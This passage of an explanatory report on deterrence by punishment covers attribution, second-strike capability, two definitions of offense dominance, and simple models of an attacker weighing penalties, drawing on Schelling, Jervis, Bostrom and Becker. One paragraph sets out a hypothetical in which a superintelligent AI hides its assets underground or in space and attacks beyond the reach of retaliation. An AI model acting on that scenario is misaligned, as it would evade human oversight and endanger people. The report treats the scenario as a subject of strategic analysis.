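# Deterring attacks that cannot be blocked: punishment, attribution and the meaning of offense dominance

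## Attacks that cannot be stopped and the threat of punishment

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by persuading the potential attacker that it would not be worthwhile. Much of its vocabulary dates from the late 1950s and the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals and neither had a dependable defense against the other's. The basic ideas are older and also apply to ordinary crimes such as burglary.

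A town that fears raiders can build a wall. If the wall is high enough, it will keep the raiders out, and if they can see how high it is, they may not bother to come. Or the town can leave its gates open and warn the raiders that after any raid its horsemen will burn the raiders' own village. The raiders could still take the town's grain, so if they stay home, it is because they expect retaliation.

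The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), described this as the difference between "fending off assault" and "making someone afraid to assault you". He pointed out that societies deal with crime mostly by punishing criminals, or threatening to, rather than by guarding and walling off everything worth stealing. The American nuclear threat against the Soviet Union worked on the same principle. Carrying it out might have killed a hundred million people but would not have stopped a Soviet attack already on its way.

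The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, a Princeton research monograph of January 1959, and developed a fuller theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards. Snyder was thinking of Cold War Europe, so denial meant troops who could keep an invader from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear retaliation. *Grand Strategy* (2025), an explainer from the foreign-policy think tank Defense Priorities, and the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still present denial and punishment as the basic division of the subject.

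Snyder granted that the line between them is not perfectly sharp, since an army that holds a frontier also kills many of the people who try to cross it. But they fail differently. The Japanese military researcher Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder as explaining that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces an enemy's capability to do harm. A wall does both, since it can discourage raiders and may still keep them out if they come anyway. A threat to burn their village works only on intentions, so it has failed once the raid begins.

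Snyder also saw a trade-off between punishment and direct defense. In a table that Yamashita bases on Snyder's 1959 monograph, a defender is generally less likely to punish an attack than to defend against it directly, but punishment would do far more damage, and the attacker would find that damage harder to estimate in advance.

### What punishment needs

When nobody can block an attack, deterrence by denial is impossible, so deterrence has to rely entirely on the threat of punishment. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, give the standard conditions for such a threat. The adversary has to hear the threat, believe it, and conclude that it would lose more by attacking than it would gain, and the defender has to be able to carry the threat out. The threat is worth believing only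 if someone notices the attack, someone identifies the attacker, the punisher survives and is willing to act, and the attacker cares about the punishment.

A break-in to a computer network may be harder to notice than a bomb. Uribe and colleagues observe that a victim may not learn of such an attack for weeks or months, which delays any response and may prevent one altogether.

Punishment also requires attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. In a cyberattack, as Uribe and colleagues explain, "who" might refer to a machine or to its owner, operator or location, and an investigator who knew all of these might still not know who was responsible. The defender also needs to know whether the attacker intended the damage and whether the evidence will convince anyone else. Denial has an advantage here because it does not depend on rapid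 and confident attribution.

Misidentification, blaming an attack on someone who did not commit it, wastes a punishment and also weakens deterrence. Schelling stressed that a threat must come with an often unspoken assurance that those who comply will not be punished. Misidentification undermines that assurance. People who expect to suffer whether or not they attack have one less reason to hold back.

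A threat of punishment also requires a force that can survive the enemy's first attack. Nuclear Policy 101 gives an example from before the nuclear age. The US Army sent bombers to Clark Air Base in the Philippines to deter Japan, but the bombers were lined up on the ground, which made them an inviting target for a Japanese first strike. Nuclear strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack a second-strike capability. Even a large arsenal does not provide one if the enemy can destroy it on the ground.

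Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that most commentators had missed this. One of them, Richard Rovere, had concluded that only a madman would attack even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and America had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of those bombers would survive at about one in a million, even if the Air Force spread them over ten sites in very strong shelters. Survival was only one of six hurdles he listed. The force had to be safe and affordable to run in peacetime. After an attack, its commanders had to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which an article from the U.S. Naval Institute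 (1964) treats as one of the most authoritative statements of American deterrence policy, set much the same standard by requiring that enough retaliatory forces survive a first strike and get through to inflict "unacceptable losses".

A punisher who survives may still not want to act. Yamashita recounts that when the Soviet Union became able to hit the American mainland, Europeans began to doubt that an American president would retaliate on their behalf. The United States still had the weapons, but using them would now put American cities at risk. This doubt about will is a large part of why Snyder rated punishment as less likely to happen than direct defense.

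Finally, the threat of punishment works only if the attacker cares about what he could lose. Schelling contrasted forcible action, which works against weeds and floods as well as armies, with the power to hurt, which needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. A driver who bullies his way through a junction relies on the other drivers to value their cars and their limbs, and Schelling noted that the tactic fails against "an unmanned vehicle". The punisher therefore has to know what the attacker values, which is harder to find out about an unknown individual than about a government with cities and an army.

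Yamashita gives a formula from the political scientist Alexander George that puts most of this in one line. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C is the cost of the attack to the attacker, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of the attack. On the left is the expected loss. On the right is the expected gain, counted only for the case in which no retaliation comes.

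That last assumption suits an invader whom a counterattack would throw back across the border, but not an attack that nobody can block. Someone who wanted to destroy a city and has done so keeps the "benefit" even if punished, so the right-hand side should be B and not (1 − p)B. Punishment then has to be more likely or more severe to deter the attack. Suppose C + R is three times B. In George's version, the attacker holds back once p exceeds one in four. If the attacker keeps the benefit regardless, p has to exceed one in three.

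The probability p also combines several of the requirements. If someone notices the attack nine times in ten, investigators then find the right culprit nine times in ten, and the punisher is then able and willing to act nine times in ten, p is about 73 percent. The attacker's indifference affects C and R instead. Both are close to zero for a person to whom death or prison is no loss, so raising p does very little to deter them.

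### Easy nukes

Most of the Cold War literature assumes that the attacker is a state. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what would happen if almost anyone could be the attacker. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom treats this difficulty as luck. He imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass can set off a nuclear explosion. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

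He then considers how a government could respond. It could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists forced out of their field would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Foreign scientists would also discover the secret independently. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken panes would remain scattered across the landscape for years. In the version he calls optimistic, many cities are lost, the survivors live without electricity or glass, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing the materials. Those executions punish people for preparing an attack rather than carrying one out, and they depend on informants and police raids to find offenders before they attack.

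Easy nukes illustrates Bostrom's more general "vulnerable world hypothesis". The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

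The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Most people want ordinary things such as money, status and comfort, but a few, called the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

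In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, civilization would fall if hundreds of people, acting independently, each destroyed one city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, meaning they would attack even if certain of being caught and punished. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than eight thousand people. Because of such actors, whether individuals or groups, he judges deterrence inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies. But the motives he lists include extortion and curiosity as well as ideological hatred, revenge and delusion, and an extortionist presumably wants to survive and so might be deterred by the threat of punishment.

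How easy a weapon has to be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a nuclear device that yielded only a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough to threaten civilization, and Bostrom expects that some group would succeed within a few years.

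Bostrom also describes the reverse case, in which only large states have nuclear weapons but some technology makes missile submarines easy to track and launches hard to detect. Neither side could then count on a second-strike capability, and each would have reason to strike first. Attackers in that world have a lot to lose, but the state that would punish them may not survive. In the easy nukes case, a large state would easily survive the loss of one city and could use all its resources to look for the attacker. But the attacker would be hard to find among everyone who owns a battery, and the threat of being found may never have mattered to them.

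Attribution would also be harder in the easy nukes scenario than it is in the actual world. Uribe and colleagues note a general consensus that fewer adversaries are capable of more severe cyberattacks, and they infer that the worst attacks should be the easiest to attribute. The same reasoning applies to atomic bombs, which only nine states possess. If anyone could make one at home, the severity of an attack would no longer narrow down the suspects.

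### Watching beforehand and investigating afterwards

Bostrom's remedy for weapons of this kind is what he calls preventive policing, which relies on monitoring people closely enough to intercept an attack while it is being prepared. In its most intensive form, everyone would wear a device that records them continuously. He says that whether such a system could work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behavior that nobody wants to forbid. For example, someone carrying a battery and a pane of glass might only be going to mend a window.

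An investigation after an attack starts from a known crime. It can focus on people connected to that crime, leave most others alone, and take months if necessary. But it comes too late to stop that attack, and it can protect other cities only if the prospect of being caught deters future attackers.

The two methods also have different measures of success. Schelling pointed out that prisons meant to keep criminals off the streets succeed by holding many of them, while prisons meant to frighten people out of crime succeed when they have to hold very few. Preventive surveillance against easy nukes has to catch nearly every plotter, since each one who gets through destroys a city. Punishment can work even if some cases go unsolved, provided that potential attackers still think the odds are bad, but it fails if many people ignore the odds.

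Bostrom accepts after-the-fact accountability for polluters who together overheat the planet. They do their damage slowly, so a state can hold them to account later, and it hardly matters if a few are missed. Accountability after the fact is less suited to a bomb in a city, where the damage is immediate and one attacker is enough to cause it.

Bostrom's definition of the semi-anarchic default condition concerns the ability to intercept people in real time, not the ability to find them later. A world in which investigators identified every attacker within a week, and never accused the wrong person, could still be semi-anarchic in his sense. Offense dominates in that world if the term means only that attacks are easier to make than to stop, but perhaps not if it means that attackers can expect to get away with it. Under either meaning, the practical question is whether reliable attribution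 can deter attacks that nobody can block.

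## Two definitions of offense dominance

The idea of offense dominance comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In his definition, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

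Jervis wanted to explain why states that would all prefer peace still arm against each other and sometimes fight. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. If the defense has the advantage, a state can dig trenches and build forts without threatening anyone, but if the offense has it, the safest course may be to attack first. In 1914, both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. They saw no such advantage at sea, because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected ships in harbor, so their navies prepared to defend themselves. The generals were wrong about land warfare, where trenches and machine guns soon proved to favor the defense.

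Jervis divided the balance between offense and defense into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that an enemy spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. On the first question, early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that a defender could spend less than an attacker. Jervis put the price of an anti-tank missile at $20,000 and that of a tank at half a million dollars, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. But later studies of the war cast doubt on the missiles' advantage, and he declined to say whether conventional weapons favored offense or defense.

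Many later writers focused on cost. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion to win, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defense. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019) describes the balance as the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks, and applies it to cyberattacks as well as conquest. One of its measures compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success.

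Van Evera (1998) proposed similar measures, such as the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. But he thought diplomacy and politics affect the balance too, so a state with reliable allies might be hard to conquer even if its own army were weak.

All of these definitions except Van Evera's describe denial-based offense dominance, a condition in which attacks are easier or cheaper to carry out than to stop. A weapon that nobody can block is the extreme case, since no amount of spending on defense would stop it.

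### Jervis on nuclear weapons

Nuclear missiles seem to be such a weapon. Jervis reported general agreement that defense against nuclear weapons was impossible, but he called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". He wrote that the result is "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense" for the security dilemma. The attacker's missiles would get through, but the victim would then destroy the attacker.

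He gave four reasons for treating the two situations as equivalent. First, security was cheap. The United States devoted less than one percent of its gross national product to deterring a direct attack, and most of that bought redundant systems as insurance against the worst contingencies planners could imagine. Second, both superpowers could have a second-strike capability at the same time, so neither had to make the other insecure. Third, neither had to match the other's forces to keep that capability. If one side spent heavily on weapons that might destroy the other's missiles on the ground, the other could cancel the effort by protecting them for much less. Fourth, neither side had an incentive to strike first in a crisis.

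A line of trenches has much the same effects. It is fairly cheap, both sides can have one, and neither gains by attacking first. But trenches, like a town wall, still protect the defender if the enemy attacks anyway, so Jervis's equivalence holds only while deterrence works.

His third reason also concerns what a state needs, which may differ from what it buys. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), the current American administration's nuclear modernization, missile defense ambitions and abandonment of arms control are consistent with a bid for "escalation dominance", roughly the ability to come out ahead however far a conflict escalates. It also argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed such dominance was achievable or safe. If that is right, governments may spend a great deal in peacetime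 on an advantage their leaders would not trust in a crisis.

Jervis admitted that deterrence has its own problems. The superpowers had interests far beyond their homelands, which could bring them into conflict even if neither wanted to expand. Security had also come to depend on resolve. Each side had to believe that the other would run a high risk of total destruction rather than sacrifice its vital interests. A state might therefore feel obliged to answer a rival's new weapons, even without a military need, because doing nothing could look weak. If one side could look resolute only by making the other look timid, the security dilemma would return in a new form.

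He thought these problems were real but less severe than those of the prenuclear era. A state has many ways to show resolve, and its rivals mostly want to know whether it will stand firm in a particular dispute. States are most likely to stand firm over what matters most to them, so both sides can convincingly threaten to fight for their own survival.

This passage does not mention attribution, but the claim that "the attacker will be destroyed in turn" depends on the victim knowing who attacked. Jervis could take that for granted because he was writing about two superpowers. If the missiles could have come from any of twenty countries, the victim's retaliatory forces might survive intact but have no target. An attacker could then hope to escape punishment, and the incentive to strike first would return.

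With that assumption made explicit, Jervis's argument implies a second definition, called attribution-based offense dominance here. Offense dominates in this sense when attacks cannot be stopped *and* attackers cannot be identified and punished reliably enough to make attacking unattractive. The reliability required depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. The labels for the two definitions are not standard, and Jervis and the other writers above do not use them. This report uses them only to distinguish the definitions.

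Critics have already objected to definitions this broad. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) recounts their complaints that Van Evera had put too many factors into the offense-defense balance for anyone to measure it, and that his main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, had become a tautology. The attribution-based definition runs the same risk. If "offense-dominant" just means that attacking is worthwhile, it is unsurprising that people attack more often in an offense-dominant world. To avoid this circularity, an analyst has to estimate the chance of identification, the punisher's ability to survive and the attacker's likely losses before looking at how many attacks occur.

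Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the old definition and treat deterrence as a separate category. An article by Karen Ruth Adams, which Harvard's Belfer Center lists in a collection on the subject, has the phrase "Offense-Defense-Deterrence Balance" in its title. That wording avoids calling a country defended when only a threat protects it.

### Four cases

The table applies the two definitions to four kinds of attack. It counts an attack as unblockable if stopping it would be ruinously expensive.

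| Attack | Can the defender block it? | Can someone identify and punish the attacker? | Denial-based definition | Attribution-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank invasion | Yes, with enough anti-tank weapons | Yes | Not offense-dominant | Not offense-dominant |
| Missile from a known state | No | Yes | Offense-dominant | Not offense-dominant |
| Untraced computer intrusion | Often | No | Not offense-dominant | Not offense-dominant |
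| Released pathogen | No | No | Offense-dominant | Offense-dominant |

The definitions disagree only about the missile. The attribution-based definition adds a condition to the denial-based one, so it can remove cases from the offense-dominant category but never add any.

The missile's place in the table also depends on the victim having a second-strike capability. If the known state could destroy all of its victim's forces in one blow, perfect attribution would be useless and the attack would be offense-dominant under both definitions. Tank attacks also depend on whether the victim can retaliate. Jervis notes that until the 1973 war, many people believed that tanks and tactical aircraft gave the attacker an advantage. If they were right, and a large army overran a small country in a week, everyone would know who had attacked, but the conquered country could no longer punish the attacker.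 Unless it had allies who would, offense would dominate under both definitions.

The "often" in the row for computer intrusions is disputable. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that attackers already have an advantage in cyber operations and that AI may increase it. The most capable AI models are becoming expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford to use them on all the systems they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If so, an untraced intrusion belongs in the same category as the pathogen. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, collected arguments on both sides and concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will make offense or defense dominant in cyberspace.

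Anonymity also makes blocking harder. Suppose a network stops 99 of every 100 break-in attempts. An attacker who risks prison each time may decide that a 1 percent chance of success is not worth it. An attacker who cannot be traced can keep trying, and after 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. A fair test of whether defenders can block an untraceable attack therefore has to measure the chance that at least one attempt succeeds over the whole campaign.

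The pathogen is assumed to be hard to contain and its release hard to deter, but both could change. If everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments, a release would be much easier to contain. If investigators could reliably trace a pathogen to the laboratory that made it, the threat of punishment could deter a release, as it can a missile attack, provided somebody was still able to punish the culprit. If a release can be neither contained nor deterred, governments can only try to stop people from making or releasing the pathogen.

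### Is there one balance?

In 2026 the blog The Course Correct published an essay objecting that there is no such thing as "the" offense-defense balance. It imagines three countries. Countryland wants to seize half of Nationplace, which is mountainous, and the attack would cost three times as much as the defense, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the ratio might fall to 1:1 because the defenders would have to spread themselves so thinly. If Countryland invaded Stateground, which has a long, exposed coast, the ratio might be 1:2. If Nationplace attacked Countryland, which is flat and open, the ratio might be 1:6.

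Neither Countryland nor Nationplace knows in advance which of them will be the attacker. The essay therefore multiplies the ratios for the two directions, 3:1 and 1:6, to get a "compound" balance of 1:2. Both countries have reason to prefer attacking. Countryland's attack would be expensive, but defending itself would cost it even more. Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which raise the cost of attacking it to the cost of defending it. The second ratio becomes 1:1 and the compound balance becomes 3:1, so both countries would now rather defend.

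But Stateground has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon. It has never used the weapon, because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls make that much less likely. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50 as a result, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is about 1:4. By that measure, Countryland's walls have made the whole system more favorable to offense.

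The numbers are invented, and the essay says it is still an open question how to combine several balances. But the point doesn't depend on the numbers, and it is not new. In 2001, Lynn-Jones urged scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance and to accept that there may be different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states. Garfinkel and Dafoe often prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance for much the same reason.

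Stateground's restraint fits neither definition. Countryland could not easily have stopped the disease, but the disease could also have killed Stateground's own citizens. That risk deterred Stateground as a threat of punishment would, without anyone having to identify the attacker or retaliate. The risk would have disappeared if Stateground had developed a vaccine and kept it secret.

The attribution-based definition faces the same objection as the older one, that the answer varies from case to case. A government may be able to trace a missile launched from an enemy's territory but have much more trouble tracing one launched from a submarine. It may be able to punish a small country but not a large one. "Offense-dominant" is therefore best applied to a particular kind of attack by a particular attacker on a particular victim. Calling a whole world offense-dominant requires a rule for combining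 these cases. A simple average would be a poor rule, because if a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, that case outweighs many in which the defender has the advantage.

### One authority or many

Under the denial-based definition, a government facing a weapon that nobody can block has to develop a defense or keep people from acquiring or using the weapon. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* follows this reasoning when it suggests that if AI can decisively strengthen defense in key areas, the world may depend less on difficult global measures such as a pause in AI development. Under the attribution-based definition, the government can also make the weapon's users easy to identify and punish, even if the weapon remains unblockable.

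Blocking missiles and deterring them through retaliation can conflict when the attacker is a known state. Someone who wants to block missiles will favor interceptors, but someone who relies on retaliation may oppose them. A state has less to fear from striking first if it expects to intercept most of the missiles its enemy has left. The Course Correct gives anti-ballistic missiles as an example of a defensive technology that can be very destabilizing.

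Offense dominance may not always be as bad as either definition suggests. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defense has a large advantage, since small forces are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the offense has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to deter attacks and the wars that still occur are large. A very large offensive advantage is less harmful because wars, though likely, tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This is plausible for some conflicts over territory, but not for attacks with a pathogen or an easily made nuclear bomb, which can be both quick and catastrophic.

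People who worry about such weapons disagree about whether the world can be safe with many independent centers of power. The pessimists often start from the "defender's dilemma," which is that a defender has to guard every opening while an attacker needs only one. After its 1984 bombing of the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

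The news aggregator PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage* summarizes the opposing argument that societies can create an "attacker's dilemma", in which attacking is a bad bet for anyone who calculates the consequences. States and other powerful groups could then cooperate without a single autocratic enforcer.

Attackers leave traces, which is the main reason for optimism. An intruder has to stay hidden through every stage of an attack, because a defender may need to notice only one mistake. The security writer Richard Bejtlich called this the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009. Bigger attacks tend to leave more evidence, and everyone who takes part could inform on the rest. Defenders can also keep their detection methods secret, so attackers don't know how much risk they are taking.

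The same arithmetic applies to either dilemma. If a building has ten doors, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being unlocked, a burglar can get in about 65 percent of the time. If a burglary has ten stages, each with an independent 10 percent chance of giving the burglar away, the owner has the same 65 percent chance of detecting it. The value of detection then depends on when it happens. A bank that notices an intruder at the eighth stage can still save its money, but a health ministry that learns of a pathogen when patients arrive in hospital is too late to stop the release.

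The attacker's dilemma is also weaker for someone who works alone, because there are no accomplices who might reveal the plan. A weapon that takes only a few ordinary steps to build, like the bomb in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, would leave few traces until it went off. Optimists accept that some people will attack out of spite or because they misjudge their chances, but expect the cooperative majority to keep the system going. The majority can do that when each offense is survivable, as with most theft and espionage, but may not be able to when one offense can kill billions.

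One reply to the optimists is that deterrence might fail against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Deterrence depends on rivals being able to monitor the places where an attacker might build its forces. A superintelligent AI, or whoever controlled one, might first move some of its assets underground or into space, out of rivals' sight, and then multiply them as fast as possible. The AI would not need human accomplices. The attacker might then use a weapon nobody had anticipated, and retaliation would destroy only the assets left in view. On this account, a balance among several powers might last for a while but would collapse once one of them had superintelligence, unless they had all agreed not to build it.

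This reply is most convincing if one side gets far ahead. If several sides have similar systems, all of them can hide their forces and keep a second-strike capability. But deterrence also requires the attacker to have something valuable that its victim can hit. During the Cold War, the superpowers could hide missiles in submarines but could not hide their cities. A superintelligent attacker that could hide nearly everything it cared about would have little reason to fear retaliation, however well its victims had hidden their own weapons.

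Other pessimists accept that mutual deterrence can work between a few powers but expect it to break down as their number grows. The United States is much stronger than North Korea but does not attack it, partly because of the damage North Korea's nuclear weapons could do. If thousands of groups had comparable weapons, one of them would sooner or later be reckless, deluded or willing to die. These pessimists conclude that a central authority must control any cheap and unblockable weapon before it spreads. In one version of the proposal, the American and Chinese governments would take control of the AI supply chain and allow the public to use AI only after restricting its dangerous abilities. The governments would have to act early, because training a system of a given ability gets cheaper over time, and enforcement becomes more intrusive as more people can afford it.

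The concern about numbers is partly right, because more actors make an attack more likely. Suppose each actor independently has a one in a thousand chance of attacking in any given year. The chance that at least one attacks that year is about 1 percent with nine actors and about 18 percent with 200, and with 10,000 an attack is almost certain. More actors also mean more suspects, which may make attribution harder and each actor more tempted to attack. But the calculation assumes that all actors are equally dangerous and leaves out how much harm each attack does. Nine reckless governments could be more dangerous than 200 cautious ones, and the world could survive many computer break-ins but perhaps not one engineered pandemic.

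Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* extends the case for control to a future in which civilization spreads across the galaxy. It proposes superintelligent surveillance aboard every space probe, since a single reckless group might be able to do harm on a galactic scale. Punishment would be a weak substitute over such distances, because news of an attack 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive and any response would take at least another 1,000.

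On Earth, finding everyone trying to build a cheap and easily hidden weapon may be harder than tracing the few people who use it. The central authority must also be tolerable to the people living under it. Some supporters of central control argue that advanced AI would produce so much wealth that even a few benevolent people in charge could give everyone a good life at little cost to themselves. They also expect those few to protect this arrangement by threatening to retaliate against any partner who tried to end it. Everyone else would depend on the goodwill of people they could not punish.

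## Models of one attacker deciding whether to risk punishment

The simplest models of deterrence by punishment have a single potential attacker, who compares the gain from an attack with the penalty that might follow. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in general in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

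Suppose an attack brings the attacker a gain of B, after subtracting the resources used to carry it out. Investigators identify the attacker with probability q, and an identified attacker suffers a penalty of P but keeps the gain. An attacker who cares only about the average outcome will hold back if qP is at least B, so q has to be at least B/P. If B is 10 and P is 100, a one-in-ten chance of identification is enough.

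A government can also lower the threshold by raising the penalty. If P were 1,000, one chance in a hundred would be enough. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely, because police and courts are expensive. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. But many judges believe that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Becker showed that if the judges are right, offenders must on balance like taking risks.

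Penalties are limited in practice, so they may not make up for poor attribution. In the model, which sets no limit, a large enough penalty could compensate for any q above zero.

### Penalties with a ceiling

A court can take everything a person owns and impose a life sentence, but it can threaten little beyond that. Suppose that the largest punishment it can impose is 100 and that the gain from the attack is 200. The threshold B/P is now 2, which no probability can reach. An attacker who is certain to be caught still comes out 100 ahead, even if they fear punishment as much as anyone else does.

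The result changes if punishment also cancels the gain, as Alexander George's formula assumes. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an attacker who gains B if nobody retaliates and loses C if somebody does. This attacker holds back once the chance of retaliation reaches B/(B + C). With a gain of 200 and a penalty of 100, the threshold is two-thirds, so deterrence becomes possible.

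Blocking some attacks also helps deter them. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) combines blocking and punishment in one model, with separate chances of catching successful and failed attackers. If both chances equal q, the penalties are equal, and the defense stops 60 percent of attacks, an attacker who would gain 200 from a successful attack has an expected gain of only 80 before any penalty. A penalty of 100 then deters the attack if q is at least 0.8. Bashir and colleagues think most real attackers, who can work across borders, are unlikely to be caught and penalized, and they put more weight on strengthening defenses, which doesn't help against an attack that cannot be blocked.

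### Penalties that come late or not at all

Identifying the attacker does little to deter an attack if nobody is able and willing to punish it. Let s be the probability that the punisher survives the attack and chooses to respond. The expected penalty falls from qP to qsP, and the threshold for q rises to B/(sP). In the original example, where B is 10 and P is 100, an s of one-half doubles the threshold to 0.2. If s is below 0.1, even certain identification does not deter the attacker.

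Delay has a similar effect, because people usually care less about losses that are further in the future. Becker allowed for this when he measured an offender's loss from prison as a discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a penalty of 100 that arrives in seven years counts for about 51 today, so the threshold for q roughly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.19. For a more impatient attacker, with a discount rate of 30 percent, it rises to 0.63.

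Discounting also limits the deterrent effect of longer sentences. If every year in prison is equally unpleasant and the offender again discounts the future at 10 percent a year, doubling a sentence from 20 years to 40 makes it seem only about 15 percent worse to the offender on the first day.

The table gives the lowest q that deters an attack when the penalty is 100. For cases with a delay, the discount rate is 10 percent.

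| Gain | Circumstances | Lowest q that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Punishment always follows identification at once | 0.10 |
| 10 | Punishment comes seven years later | 0.19 |
| 10 | The punisher acts only half the time | 0.20 |
| 10 | The punisher acts half the time, seven years later | 0.39 |
| 200 | The attacker keeps the gain | None |
| 200 | The attacker loses the gain if punished | 0.67 |

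The value of s depends partly on what the punisher wants once the harm is done. If retaliating would then leave the victim 50 worse off and bring it no benefit, the victim will prefer to do nothing. An attacker who works this out beforehand will treat s as zero and attack, however good the investigators are. Much of Schelling's work on threats concerns this problem. He looked for ways a country could commit itself in advance, so that backing down later would be hard.

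A victim that expects more attacks has a reason to punish the first one, because punishment may discourage the next attacker. If that deterrence is worth more than 50 to the victim, the threat becomes credible again. This reason is weaker if the first attack leaves the victim with little to protect. Criminal courts mostly avoid this problem because judges are paid to sentence prisoners and usually have nothing to fear from them.

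Deterring an attacker is harder if several governments have to agree before anyone can retaliate. Aambø considers a coalition of states that jointly owns a deterrent and votes on whether to use it. No existing alliance does this. Suppose the coalition has four members and that after a real attack each one independently votes to retaliate with probability 0.8. The coalition retaliates 41 percent of the time if the vote has to be unanimous, and 82 percent of the time if three votes are enough. Suppose also that the attacker's gain would equal the penalty, and that punishment would take away the gain as well. The attacker then holds back if the chance of retaliation is at least one-half, so it would attack if the vote had to be unanimous but not if three votes were enough.

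If a single vote were enough, the coalition would almost always retaliate after a real attack, but it would also retaliate more often against an innocent state. If each of four members had a 10 percent chance of wrongly voting to retaliate, the coalition would retaliate wrongly 34 percent of the time if it needed one vote, compared with 0.4 percent if it needed three. In Aambø's simulations of four-member coalitions, majority voting usually gave the best balance between failing to retaliate after a real attack and retaliating wrongly. He assumes that the members judge independently, which allies who share intelligence would not do.

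### Liability afterwards and rules beforehand

If penalties after the fact are too weak, a government can regulate what people do before any harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983), compares the two approaches for accidents and identifies four considerations. The first favors liability when the people running a risk know more about it than the authorities do. The next two favor regulation when those people could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. The fourth is administrative cost. Courts deal only with cases in which somebody complains of harm, while inspectors also have to check people who will never cause any.

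Shavell gave the comparison a mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). People choose how much to spend on care, x, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would do harm h, the best choice for society minimizes

x + p(x)h

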